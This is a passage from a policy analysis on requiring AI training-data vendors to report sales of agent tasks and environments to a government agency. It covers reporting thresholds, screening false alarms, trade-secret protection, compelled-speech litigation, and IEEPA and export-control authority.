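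The volume of filings is high largely because the Treasury set the threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. GAO calculated that an adjusted threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023 and would have cut filings by at least 90 percent in each year since 2014. The lawmakers Hill and Davidson asked FinCEN to raise its thresholds, citing an estimate that complying with the Bank Secrecy Act costs the financial sector $59 billion a year (Orrick 2026).

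Data vendors might file about 400 reports a year, or eight a week, few enough for one analyst to read them all. Routine reporting also spares vendors from deciding which customers look suspicious. But most reports would describe lawful business by well-known companies.

Banks must also file a suspicious activity report on a transaction of $5,000 or more if they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the money comes from crime. These reports seem far more productive than cash reports. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, opened 11.7 percent of their 2025 investigations because of a bank filing, according to FinCEN. Suspicious activity reports started 89.3 percent of those cases and cash reports 9.2 percent, although banks and other businesses filed 4.5 times as many cash reports. Relative to the number filed that year, suspicious activity reports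 started about 40 times as many cases as cash reports. The comparison is rough, since some cases may have begun with reports from earlier years, and the IRS is only one of many agencies that use the reports.

Banks and other financial institutions filed more than 2.3 million suspicious activity reports in 2019, according to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), and 4.8 million in 2025. Doubling the dollar thresholds for filing would have cut cash reports by 65 percent but suspicious activity reports by only 21 percent, according to a FinCEN analysis that GAO cited in 2020.

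The Treasury has tried other remedies. In October 2025 it issued guidance on suspicious activity reports, and an official said the department wanted to "de-prioritize low-value activity" (FinCEN, 2025). A broader proposal followed in April 2026. According to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026), Treasury officials said that existing programmes too often measure success by the volume of policies and reports.

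A duty to report only suspicious sales would work poorly for data vendors. A bank can compare a customer with thousands of similar ones, but a vendor with three customers has little idea what is normal. It would also be reporting a customer that provides a large part of its revenue. A vendor might never file if the penalties for not reporting were light, or file on every customer if they were heavy.

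Under the third arrangement, businesses keep the records and officials ask them to run searches. FinCEN can send the names of suspects to financial institutions, which search their accounts and report any matches. In 2025 it sent 1,065 such requests, covering 6,883 people and companies, to 13,887 institutions, which reported 64,259 matches, about nine for each name. But investigators need a name before they can ask, and GAO estimated that only a quarter of law enforcement agencies could have used these requests instead of cash reports without losing efficiency.

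An agency looking for undeclared agent projects would often not know which customers to ask vendors about. It could ask about products instead, for example which customers had received more than 100 tasks of four hours or longer since January. Asking a few dozen vendors would take little effort, and most customer information would stay out of government hands. But the agency would learn nothing until it thought to ask, and by then the customer might have finished training.

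For undeclared projects, the best arrangement is probably a short routine report on large sales, an extra report on suspicious sales of any size, and a full file that the vendor keeps. The threshold for routine reports would make the reports on suspicious sales more useful. Officials told GAO that criminals change their behaviour to avoid cash reports, which makes them easier to detect in other ways. Banks now report more than 900,000 instances a year of customers apparently splitting up cash transactions. A developer that asked a vendor to divide a $600,000 order into seven invoices would likewise give the vendor a reason to report the sale as suspicious.

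### Combining reports from several vendors

The San Francisco vendor knows only about its own sale. Suppose that, in the same year, a second vendor reports selling the Singapore company 400 browser tasks for $400,000, and a labelling firm reports supplying 30 accountants for eight weeks, for $960,000, to a Californian company that wanted tasks written in its own software. Each sale looks ordinary, but if the Californian company has the same Chinese parent as the Singapore company, one group has spent $1.96 million on teaching models to do office work. At 40 hours a week, the accountants worked 9,600 hours. If each task took 12 hours to write and check, they produced about 800 more tasks.

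To find connected customers, the agency would have to match them by registration number and owner, because their names would not reveal the connection. It would also have to remove duplicate reports. If a broker arranged the second sale, the broker and the vendor might both report it, and counting both reports would overstate the total by $400,000. A contract number on each report would let the agency identify the duplicates.

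Data vendors should add up their own sales to a customer to decide whether to file, but list each sale separately and leave it to the agency to combine them. Banks have to combine a customer's cash transactions across branches and machines before they file, and GAO found that they interpret this rule differently. One large bank collected details on anyone handling $500 or more, while three others waited until a transaction passed $10,000. Some combined reports mixed unrelated transactions and were hard for investigators to follow, and one bank had come across reports with more than 750 parties.

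Large groups would appear in the records often. In 2023, law enforcement opened 52 percent of cash reports that named more than 50 parties, compared with 2.3 percent of all cash reports, but GAO cautions that this may only mean that longer reports match more searches. Similarly, an agency that ranked customers by number of reports would find mostly the biggest companies, which are the least likely to be hidden.

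### Comparing purchases with what developers declare

Several developers openly train agents. OpenAI sells ChatGPT Agent to the public, so an official would learn little from a report that it had bought another hundred website copies. A purchase becomes informative when it conflicts with a rule or with what the buyer has told the government. The sale might break a ban on selling long tasks to subsidiaries of certain companies, the buyer might not have registered as required, or it might have told the government that it makes only simple tools. Without such a conflict, the agency would get useful statistics on the trade but no leads.

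Hausenloy and colleagues want developers to report their datasets to an auditor. Regulators would ask for the datasets' size, sources and composition, how developers filter them, and any significant changes in practice. Developers would submit this through a secure digital platform, and the duty would apply only above a spending threshold.

Suppose a developer declares that it used 2,000 purchased tasks last year, while vendors report delivering 2,900. The developer might explain that 400 of the other tasks arrived in December and had not yet been used, that it kept 250 for testing, and that it threw out 150 as faulty. That would leave 100 unexplained. An official should care more about what those tasks are than how many there are, because 100 spreadsheet exercises matter less than 100 day-long tasks with access to email and payments.

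A developer could also declare more tasks than vendors report selling to it. It may have bought some abroad or made them in-house, or a vendor may have failed to file. Comparing the two sets of records would help the agency check vendors as well as developers, provided both used the same definition of a task.

### How many alarms would be false

Even a good screening method would produce many false alarms, because most purchases have nothing to do with a hidden project. Suppose the agency receives 400 reports in a year, 20 of which concern agent projects that developers should have registered but did not. Its screen flags any order that includes many long tasks and comes from a customer missing from the register. If the screen catches 80 percent of the 20 and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 380, then 38 of the 54 flagged reports are false alarms. These figures are invented, and nobody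 has measured how well such a screen would work.

| | Undeclared agent project | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 38 | 54 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 342 | 346 |
| Total | 20 | 380 | 400 |

Only 16 of the 54 flagged reports, or about 30 percent, concern an undeclared project. The 38 false alarms might include testing companies, university laboratories, developers registered under a parent's name and companies that use long tasks to train a modest tool. If only four of the 400 reports concerned undeclared projects, the same screen would flag about three of them and about 40 others, so roughly one flagged report in 13 would concern an undeclared project.

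A stricter screen would raise fewer false alarms but would probably miss more projects. The agency can do better by screening all of a customer's reports together. Suppose the 400 reports come from 100 customers with four reports each, and five of these customers have undeclared projects. If the agency screened every report separately and the errors were independent, each innocent customer would have a 34 percent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.9⁴), and about 33 innocent customers would be flagged. If it screened each customer's combined reports once, with the same error rates, it would flag about ten innocent customers and four of the five with undeclared projects.

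### What a follow-up inquiry would require

A flagged report is only a reason to ask questions. Buying tasks is lawful, so the agency would have to show that the customer signed a false statement or trained an agent it should have registered.

An analyst could begin without contacting anyone, by searching the register for the customer's parent, reading its public product announcements and looking for earlier reports. The analyst would then ask the vendor for its file, including the exact tasks it delivered and any emails about pass rates. To judge the tasks, the analyst would need to run the environment and understand the grader. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that governments would have to build the expertise to evaluate such material.

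Next, the agency would ask the customer which model had trained on the tasks, how long the model could work without approval and who else had received the tasks. If the answers were unconvincing, it might examine training records or test the model. A simple test would compare the model's results on the purchased tasks with its results on new tasks of the same kind. A score of 85 percent on the purchased tasks and 50 percent on new ones would suggest that the developer had trained on the purchased tasks. Similar scores would prove little, because good training should also improve results on new tasks. Hausenloy and colleagues describe an emerging technique called proof-of-training-data, which would let an auditor verify the datasets a developer used.

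Each of these steps requires more legal power than the one before. Anyone can read a product announcement, but the agency would need authority to demand a vendor's file, to compel a customer to answer and to test a private model. It would also need a rule for how much suspicion justifies the next step, since two-thirds of the companies it flagged might have done nothing wrong.

The work would be manageable. Suppose each of the 54 flagged reports concerns a different customer. An analyst first spends two hours of desk research on each and clears 20 false alarms. The analyst then spends ten hours reading the vendors' files on each of the remaining 34, clearing ten more false alarms and wrongly dismissing one real project. Questioning the last 23 customers takes 60 hours each. The total is 1,828 hours, a little less than one full-time job. The work would require knowledge of both accounting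 law and machine learning, so the agency would probably divide it among several specialists.

The agency should record how each inquiry ends, which is feasible with 54 inquiries a year, and tell the vendor whether its report was useful. Bank regulators have struggled to give such feedback. GAO found in 2022 that law enforcement agencies largely did not collect data on how they used bank reports, so FinCEN could not tell banks which ones helped. The Justice Department tried to gather the statistics Congress had asked for, but none of the agencies it contacted supplied them. FinCEN has relied partly on satisfaction surveys, and 91 percent of those who answered in 2025 found the data valuable. But GAO found response rates of only 2 to 10 percent for the 2018 to 2022 surveys.

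Investigating the flagged reports would show the agency how many of its alarms were false, but very little about the projects it missed. In the example, four undeclared projects are among the 346 reports that the screen did not flag. If the agency investigated 20 of these at random each year, it would find at least one of the four only about one year in five. It would be more likely to learn of a missed project from a former employee, or when the developer released its agent.

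## Trade secrets, confidentiality and compelled disclosure

To run such inquiries, the agency would have to keep a record of who ordered which tasks from whom. Developers would object to the record's existence, however carefully officials used it.

### What an order book gives away

Suppose a developer known for its programming model buys 50 legal tasks in January, 400 in March and 2,000 in June. Each of the June tasks would take a lawyer most of a day and uses copies of document-review and court-filing software. A rival that saw these orders could guess that the developer would soon sell a legal agent. The rival could release its own agent sooner, hire the best lawyers first, or order the final mix of tasks without paying for the experiments that led to it. If the orders suddenly stopped, the rival could also guess that the training might have failed.

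Developers share their training plans with vendors in confidence. Some left Scale AI when they thought a rival might see those plans, and Meta suspended its Mercor contracts when it thought a hacker might. A government file would combine orders now scattered across dozens of vendors, so one theft could expose every developer's plans. The Commerce Department would be a likely department to hold the file, and in 2023 hackers based in China got into the email of Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary.

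xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has already made this objection in court against a much milder duty. Its complaint, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), called training datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public". A later motion, quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, said that even a public summary "hands competitors a roadmap".

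The premium for exclusive products, which objectors could also cite, is weak evidence of how much a leaked report would harm a developer. At the four- to fivefold prices that Barber and Denain reported, exclusivity would add $6 million to $8 million to a $2 million order. Developers pay this much to stay ahead, but exclusivity only stops the vendor from selling the same tasks to a rival. It does not hide the purchase. A rival that read a leaked report would learn that 2,000 legal tasks existed without getting any of them.

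The secrets are also less safe today than the objection implies. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 35 vendors has a 5 percent chance of a serious breach in a year, and a well-guarded government file has a 2 percent chance. If the vendors' risks were independent, there would be an 83 percent chance that at least one lost its records (1 − 0.95³⁵). A thief who breached one vendor would get about one thirty-fifth of the trade's orders, along with the tasks themselves, while a thief who breached the government file would see everyone's orders. Developers have good reason to fear the rare large theft more than the frequent small ones, because only the complete file would show a developer's whole programme.

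### Who would read the reports

The harm from disclosing a trade secret depends mostly on who receives it. Publication is the worst case, because information that becomes generally known stops being a trade secret and no court can restore that status. Disclosure to a single rival is nearly as bad, since a rival is best able to use the information. A report to an agency does little commercial harm unless somebody leaks, steals or releases it, because the agency does not sell AI models.

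An outside auditor poses a greater risk to confidentiality than a government agency if it also works for other developers. Hausenloy and colleagues do not settle which of the two should receive datasets from vendors and developers. They name a third-party evaluator in their summary but a government auditor in their fuller description. They propose strict security to address confidentiality concerns, which would protect against hackers but would not stop an auditor from passing confidential information to its next client.

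Even published totals could reveal a secret. If only two developers bought biology tasks last year and the agency announced that sales came to 900, each could subtract its own purchases and learn the other's. The agency would have to withhold any total that covers only a few buyers, and in this trade many totals would.

### What the law would protect

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information they learn at work, unless another law authorises it. Offenders can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their jobs. The act covers a company's operations and confidential statistics as well as its inventions, so it would probably cover a report of an order for 2,000 legal tasks. It does not generally apply to an outside auditor's staff. An agency can also sometimes authorise a release through its own regulations, if Congress gave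 it that power.

Members of the public could request the reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act's fourth exemption lets an agency withhold confidential commercial information obtained from others. Courts used to let agencies withhold information that companies had to submit mainly where its release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that test in Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media (2019), a case about a newspaper's request for each store's food stamp revenue. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. It did not decide whether the promise is necessary.

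Vendors should meet this test easily, since several refused to discuss their customers with Forbes. The agency could settle the open question by printing a promise of confidentiality on the form. Congress could remove any remaining doubt by exempting the reports from the Freedom of Information Act, as it did for the reports that banks file. Even then, a congressional committee investigating sales to China could demand the reports and publish parts of them, because the act does not entitle an agency to withhold records from Congress.

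A promise of secrecy could also require the government to pay compensation if it broke that promise. Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984) concerned data that Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency to register pesticides. Between 1972 and 1978, the pesticide statute promised to protect data that companies marked as trade secrets. The Supreme Court held that if the agency disclosed data from those years, or used them to help a competitor, it could be taking Monsanto's property and the government would owe compensation. Companies that submitted data after 1978 had no such claim, because Congress had by then told them how the agency might use and release the data.

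Drafters who expect the government to publish vendors' reports one day should say so in the law before the first vendor files. If the law promises confidentiality and officials break the promise, the developer may be compensated, but its rivals will still know what it was buying. Data vendors would also have a stronger claim to compensation than Monsanto had for the data it submitted after 1978, because Monsanto received permission to sell a pesticide in return, whereas vendors need no permission to sell graded tasks.

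Oregon offers some evidence of how an agency treats such secrets in practice. Since 2018, the state has required drugmakers to explain large price rises. It publishes their reports without the trade secrets, though it may publish those too if the public interest requires it. The drugmakers' trade association, PhRMA, challenged the law in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, issued its decision in 2025, and it is the most useful ruling for assessing a reporting duty on vendors.

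By May 2020, drugmakers had claimed 4,865 trade secrets in 1,112 reports, an average of more than four per report. By PhRMA's account, the number of claims had passed 10,500 by the end of 2023. Oregon had not published any of the claimed secrets when the court ruled. An agency can evidently keep secrets for years, but companies will mark almost everything as secret if they have to choose item by item. A law that kept every vendor's report confidential would avoid thousands of such claims.

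The court rejected PhRMA's argument that any publication in the public interest would take property without compensation. The dissenting judge agreed with the court on this point, because Oregon's trade-secret laws had long contained a public-interest exception and drugmakers could not reasonably expect absolute protection. According to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day*, PhRMA has asked the Supreme Court whether companies in highly regulated industries can ever expect their secrets to stay protected. Data vendors are hardly regulated, so they could argue that they expected much more secrecy than a drugmaker.

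### xAI's case and the compelled-speech objection

Keeping reports confidential would not answer the separate objection that the government may not force a company to speak. xAI has raised both this objection and a trade-secret objection against California's AB 2013, which has applied since 1 January 2026. The law requires developers of generative AI that Californians can use to publish a summary of their training data. According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026), the summary must cover where the data came from, when the developer collected them, and whether it licensed or purchased any, so developers must already tell the public something about their purchases. LawAI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have published summaries.

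xAI sued three days before the law took effect. It argued that the law compels speech in breach of the First Amendment, destroys the value of its trade secrets in breach of the Fifth, and is too vague to satisfy the Fourteenth. The vagueness claim rests partly on the word "high-level". As Goodwin (2026) explains, the law does not specify how much detail a high-level summary needs, and nobody has issued guidance.

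On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement while the case continued. According to PPC Land, he found that xAI had described its secrets too generally to distinguish them from common knowledge in the field. A developer challenging a duty on data vendors could avoid this mistake by citing the quantity, subject and date of a particular order.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI's arguments and cited their court's recent rulings on drug prices and climate reports, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). If xAI wins on narrow grounds, such as vagueness, the ruling will matter little for vendors. A broad ruling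 on speech could threaten AI disclosure laws in Illinois and New York as well as California, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

The outcome will depend largely on which level of scrutiny the judges apply. Under strict scrutiny, which xAI wants, the government must show that the law is the narrowest means to a compelling end, and most laws fail. Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial interest and a law that reasonably fits it. Under the rational-basis test that California prefers, nearly any sensible disclosure rule would survive.

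In the Oregon case, the Ninth Circuit distinguished reports to an agency from messages that a company must give customers or the public. It described two earlier cases about reporting duties that closely resemble one on data vendors. In one, a lawyer objected to Form 8300, on which businesses name customers who pay large sums in cash. A federal appeals court ruled against him because he only had to pass on information that his clients had given him voluntarily. In the other, an investment manager objected to telling the Securities and Exchange Commission every quarter which shares it controlled. The manager lost under a standard close to rational basis, although its holdings could reveal its strategy, much as a data vendor's order book reveals a developer's.

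The Ninth Circuit found this approach sounder but did not have to adopt it, because Oregon's law survived intermediate scrutiny anyway. It also explained why two California reporting laws had failed. One made online businesses judge whether their services might harm children, and the other made social media companies explain how they defined categories such as hate speech. In the children's case, the court had rejected California's argument that a confidential report could not violate the First Amendment.

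On 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit allowed California to require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but found that the state probably could not require them to report their suppliers' and customers' emissions. It also found that making companies predict their own climate risks was probably unconstitutional, because such predictions involve subjective judgement (National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*).

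A vendor would have a weaker legal objection to a form that asked only for facts than to one that made it predict whether the customer's agent would be dangerous. A requirement to report the vendor's own sale, including the customer's name, the number of tasks and the price, is therefore the easiest to defend. Requiring the customer's stated purpose is probably defensible too, if the vendor only has to repeat what the customer said. The form for reporting a suspicious sale should likewise ask what happened, for instance whether the customer hid its parent company, and leave the conclusion to the agency. Defining each field clearly would also remove the argument that the duty is too vague.

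These rulings may not last. On 22 June 2026, the Supreme Court asked the federal government whether it should hear the Oregon case. The Court makes such a request in only about a dozen cases a term, and the request signals some interest in taking the case, according to Morgan (2026), *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*. xAI had already filed a brief supporting the drugmakers, according to the docket in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* (2026). A federal duty would be easier to defend than these state laws, because a court is likely to give national security more weight than the wish to inform shoppers or investors.

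### Putting less in the file

Criminal penalties do not deter a foreign intelligence service, so a drafter should also limit what a thief could find in the reports. A report should still include the vendor's name, the length of the tasks and the tools the agent may use, because the agency needs these to recognise agent training and ask for more information. Most other fields could be less detailed or stay in the vendor's own records.

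| Change to the report | What a rival could no longer learn from it | What the agency would lose |
|---|---|---|
| A code instead of the customer's name | Whose order it is, unless the size gives it away | Time, because it must ask another office for the name |
| A broad category instead of the subject, with a box for listed dangerous subjects | Whether an office agent is learning law or accounting | Dangerous subjects that nobody thought to list |
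| A price range instead of the price | The cost of each task, which hints at its quality | Exact totals for customers who buy from several vendors |
| No field for exclusivity | Which tasks the developer values most | Very little |
| The quarter of delivery instead of the dates | When a product might appear | Signs that orders are speeding up, and any chance to act before delivery |
| End use kept in the vendor's file | What product the developer plans | Mismatches between the order and its stated purpose |

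The report would lose the least usefulness if the agency dropped the exclusivity field, and the most if it moved the end-use statement elsewhere, because the Singapore company's order looked odd only beside its claim to be building a simple assistant. The agency could avoid this loss by having the customer choose from a short list of descriptions, such as "works unsupervised for more than an hour" and "acts only when asked". An official could still compare the answer with the order, and the answer would reveal little about the product.

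Reporting order values as ranges makes it harder to add up purchases. The three orders linked to the Singapore company's Chinese parent were worth $600,000, $400,000 and $960,000, or $1.96 million in total. If vendors reported each order as either $100,000 to $500,000 or $500,000 to $1 million, the agency would know only that the total was between $1.1 million and $2.5 million. If the threshold for a closer review were $1.5 million, the agency could not tell whether the orders met it. It could ask the three vendors for exact figures, but only after it had connected the orders.

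Delaying reports would help protect trade secrets, because details of an order are most useful to a rival before the product appears. Investment managers report their holdings up to 45 days after the end of each quarter, so their rivals see trades that are weeks or months old. The same rule would let a data vendor report deliveries made on 1 March, 1 April and 1 May in two batches, due in mid-May and mid-August. By August the developer might have finished training. A delay of this length would suit a government that wants to understand the trade, but the reports would come too late to stop a sale. The government could compromise by requiring prompt reports only on long tasks and listed subjects.

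**Customer codes.** Reports could identify each customer by its government registration number instead of its name, provided that a separate office kept the list matching numbers to names. This would protect large developers such as OpenAI, which have the most to lose from being identified, less than small ones, because only a handful of companies could be behind an order for $50 million of tasks.

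**Matching by a third party.** Vendors could send their reports to an independent body, which would combine each customer's purchases and pass on only the files of customers that met the government's criteria. In the earlier example, the agency would receive only about 14 of the 100 customers' files. Vendors could replace each customer's name with a scrambled version of its registration number, so that the body would not hold names. The scrambling would need a secret key, because otherwise a thief could scramble the numbers of every known AI developer and look for matches.

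The matching body would become the new target for thieves, and its staff would need their own legal duty of secrecy because the Trade Secrets Act would not normally cover them. The agency could also no longer search old reports itself when it learned something new. If it discovered that one vendor's customers were fronts for a listed company, it would have to ask the matching body to run the search. This seems acceptable, provided that the agency can demand a search within days.

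With about 400 reports a year, the agency could limit access to a few analysts, log every search and store the file offline. Analysts who understand agent training could easily find work with a developer, and would remember what its rivals had ordered. Banning them from such jobs for a year or two after they leave would help, but would also put off good applicants. Narrow access would make it harder for export-control officials to notice a buyer they were already investigating, so they would need a way to submit names for the analysts to check.

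Penalties deter some insiders from leaking confidential reports, but not all. Natalie Mayflower Edwards, an adviser at FinCEN, gave suspicious activity reports to a BuzzFeed News journalist and received a six-month prison sentence in 2021. By then journalists around the world had published stories based on more than 2,000 of the reports. Governments can also release filings by accident. California once required charities to file the names of their main donors in confidence, then mistakenly put nearly 2,000 of the forms on its website. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement in 2021, partly because the state had hardly used the forms in its investigations. The case concerned donors' freedom of association, which a company buying accounting tasks could not easily claim, but it is a further reason to drop reporting fields that nobody uses.

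The most sensible report would probably give a government-issued customer code, broad subjects, price ranges and end uses from a fixed list, while the vendor keeps the full details on file. Officials could still spot most suspicious orders, but a thief would get only coded customers and rough quantities. Independent matching would be worth adding if developers still distrusted the agency.

### Sellers who need not report

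Vendors also worry that customers will move their orders to suppliers that don't have to report, such as foreign companies or sellers below the threshold, or give the work to their own staff. Some developers already make environments in-house to keep their priorities confidential, and a reporting duty would give them more reason to do so.

Vendors' confidentiality agreements commonly allow disclosures that the law requires, but many also oblige the vendor to warn the customer first. A warning would be harmless before a routine report but could ruin a report of a suspicious sale. The law would have to override the duty to warn, as it does for banks, and developers would know that their supplier might report them without telling them.

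Nobody has measured how many customers would leave, but a rough calculation shows how much one would have to gain by leaving. Suppose an American developer wants 2,000 tasks at $1,000 each, and a foreign vendor that files no reports offers the same number at the same price, but one in five is too faulty to use. Mechanize estimates $2,400 in computing per task, so the 400 faulty tasks would waste $960,000 of computing and $400,000 of the price. The developer would switch only if avoiding the report were worth more than about $1.4 million to it.

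Exclusive rights to the same 2,000 tasks would add at least $6 million to the price. If even a quarter of that premium reflected a wish for secrecy, the developer would switch to a foreign vendor to avoid detailed reporting. It would have much less reason to switch if the report contained only a code, a range and a broad subject. Vendors therefore benefit from a short, well-protected form, and more so as foreign tasks improve.

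## Legal authority, and reach over foreign buyers and sellers

No American law requires data vendors to file even the shortest version of this report. The government could look for authority in laws passed for other purposes, or ask Congress for a new one. This section tests each law against three orders from earlier sections: the 300 long tasks for the Californian company that has told nobody it is building agents, Tencent's order for a ready-made set of legal questions, and the 300 tasks that the San Francisco vendor built for the Singapore company with a Chinese parent.

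### Emergency powers and informational materials

The Commerce Department based the cloud proposal on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. Once the President declares an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat, IEEPA lets the government block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The government can also require people to keep records of these transactions and report them, so the act could support both customer checks and sales reports.

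Tencent and the Singapore company clearly have a foreign interest in what they buy. Tencent would probably have one even if it bought through a subsidiary in California. But if Americans own and finance the undeclared Californian project, and it buys from an American vendor, IEEPA gives the government no authority over the sale.

The declared emergency also has to cover the problem. The cloud proposal and the Justice Department's bulk-data rule rely on emergencies concerning foreign hacking and foreign access to Americans' data. Neither obviously covers a Chinese company buying accounting exercises, so the President would probably need to issue a new order. That would be easy, since courts have rarely questioned a President's judgement that an emergency exists.

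The Berman Amendment, which Congress added to IEEPA in 1988 and widened in 1994, is a more serious obstacle. It bars the President from using IEEPA to regulate trade in "information or informational materials", directly or indirectly. Its examples include publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs and news feeds. A literal reading might protect everything a data vendor sells. A duty to report sales would interfere with trade less than a ban would, but a vendor could argue that the duty still regulates trade indirectly.

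The Justice Department met the same obstacle when it restricted sales of Americans' personal data. Its regulation *Information or informational materials* (eCFR) limits the exemption to expressive material and excludes data that is "technical, functional, or otherwise non-expressive". *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) gives the department's reasons. IEEPA expressly lets the President define its terms, and the President had delegated that power to the Attorney General. The amendment's examples are all works or media that carry ideas. Congress had also deliberately left unprotected any material that does not yet exist when the parties make their deal, which suggests that it never meant to protect every exchange of information.

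A court might read the exemption more broadly than the Justice Department does. In 2020, federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked the first attempt to ban TikTok, partly because its users exchange films, photographs and news. The department's definition is easier to defend for a list of phone locations than for a lawyer's model answers.

An RL environment would probably fall outside the exemption as the department defines it, because its parts are functional. A copy of Excel responds to clicks, and a grading program returns a score. A legal question with a worked answer is harder to classify because it resembles a page from a textbook. The government could argue that the buyer wants to train a machine on the answer rather than read it, but developers also buy many ordinary books for that purpose.

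This question may not matter for tasks made to order. The department's definition excludes anything not fully created at the time of the transaction, and its first example is a dataset that a seller builds to a foreign buyer's specifications. The Singapore company's 300 tasks would therefore not qualify for the exemption, however well written they were. Tencent's ready-made questions are the most likely to qualify.

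### Dagher's proposal

The bulk-data rule does not apply to most training data today, because it excludes data that does not relate to an individual. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Ibrahim Dagher (2026), a law and doctoral student at Yale, proposes filling that gap without a new statute. The President would declare the supply of AI development services to China and other countries of concern an emergency, and the Justice Department would write a companion rule.

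Dagher's proposed rule would ban direct sales to Chinese AI developers on a government list. For every other customer, the vendor would have to find out who owns it and what it will train with the data, and would be liable if it ignored obvious signs. The rule would cover data made to a customer's specifications, but not open-source environments or datasets available to the general public. He argues that treating the sale as a service would satisfy the First Amendment and avoid the Berman Amendment.

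He also thinks the rule would be easier to enforce than most controls on data. Vendors have only a handful of well-known customers, and by one industry count four American companies hold more than 75 percent of the market. Under existing law, whistleblowers receive 10 to 30 percent of the penalties for IEEPA violations, and these vendors employ tens of thousands of contractors who could report violations. But contractors such as Katya, the Mercor writer, may know their buyer only as "the client", which weakens the point about whistleblowers.

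Dagher is probably right that the President could reach most custom sales to Chinese developers. He claims that existing law is enough, but his proposal would need a new order and a new rule, though not a new statute. After the February 2024 order on personal data, the Justice Department took more than 13 months to bring a rule into force.

His focus on services is legally cautious, but it leaves a large gap because it doesn't cover finished products. Some of the reported Chinese purchases were of off-the-shelf datasets, and ChinaTalk's main worry is that Chinese developers buy the same products American developers have already tried. A vendor could build an environment for an American customer, wait, and then sell the finished product to Tencent. Dagher says the bulk-data rule also rests on the sale of data as a service, but the rule prohibits sales of existing databases too, and that part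 depends on the argument that such data is not expressive. A drafter could use the same argument to cover ready-made environments and take the legal risk only in covering sets of written questions and answers.

Hovde, of Americans for Responsible Innovation, writes that much of this activity lies outside the authority of BIS, the export-control bureau. This does not contradict Dagher, who would use IEEPA and the Justice Department instead. Hovde was writing in September 2025, mainly about labelled data, and her view needs some qualification for environments, because they are software.

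### Export controls on environments, graders and tasks

The EAR, the export rules that BIS runs, have their own basis in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so the Berman Amendment does not limit them. They apply to American items, including software, anywhere in the world, according to Steptoe's *Artificial Intelligence and the Landscape of US National Security Law* (2024). Items on the Commerce Control List need a licence for some destinations. Everything else is classed as EAR99, and exporters can usually send it abroad without a licence.

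An imitation of Excel that an American vendor sends to Singapore as a training environment is software, and so is its grading program. Both are probably EAR99, since Steptoe found no control-list entry that broadly covers general-purpose AI software, let alone imitation spreadsheets. BIS therefore has jurisdiction over the environment but does not currently require a licence for most customers.

A written task or rubric counts as technology only if it contains information necessary to develop, produce or use some item. A model answer about contract law does not, but a worked solution to a problem about designing chips or running a plant that makes certain chemicals might, even if its writer meant it as an exercise. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* applies the same reasoning to chatbots. In tests by the Law Reform Institute, models from all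 four American developers it examined produced information that probably counts as controlled military data in at least one category. An engineer paid to write a difficult problem could presumably produce such information too.

The EAR do not apply to published material, meaning software or information that the public can get and pass on without restriction. This exclusion covers open benchmarks, GitHub projects and the environments on Prime Intellect's free hub, but not a dataset that a vendor sells under a contract forbidding resale. It may also not cover a worked solution that assembles scattered public facts, because nobody has published the assembled version.

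EAR99 items still need a licence when the buyer is on the Entity List, because most entries cover every item subject to the EAR. An American vendor that sent an environment to Z.ai after Z.ai was listed would probably have needed one. ChinaTalk writes that "almost everything is kosher" in the current market, and Dagher writes that virtually no laws govern these sales. Both are broadly right, but a vendor that relied on them without checking the Entity List could be in serious legal trouble. The Entity List rule probably wouldn't cover a text-only set of legal questions, because such a set is neither software nor technology.

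The EAR also have limited reach over services such as rented computing. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners using American software over the internet. If the San Francisco vendor kept its environment on its own servers and let the Singapore company's model connect to it, the vendor could watch every attempt, but the sale might fall outside export law. Supplying accountants to write tasks abroad would also mostly fall outside it, unless the accountants passed on controlled technology or helped with something like weapons or foreign military intelligence.

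BIS could still use its existing power to control training environments. Its November 2026 rule makes the need for a licence depend on whom a foreign data centre serves. A similar control could require a licence when a vendor knows that its environment will train a model for a company with a Chinese parent. Vendors would then have to investigate their customers to find out whether a sale needed a licence, much as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes for chip suppliers. The chip control also continues after delivery, so a data centre may need authorisation for chips it already has if it starts serving a restricted company, according to National Law Review. That works for chips in a data centre, but BIS would have little chance of noticing if a training environment it had allowed a vendor to deliver were later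 used for a restricted company.

### What happened when Commerce acted quickly

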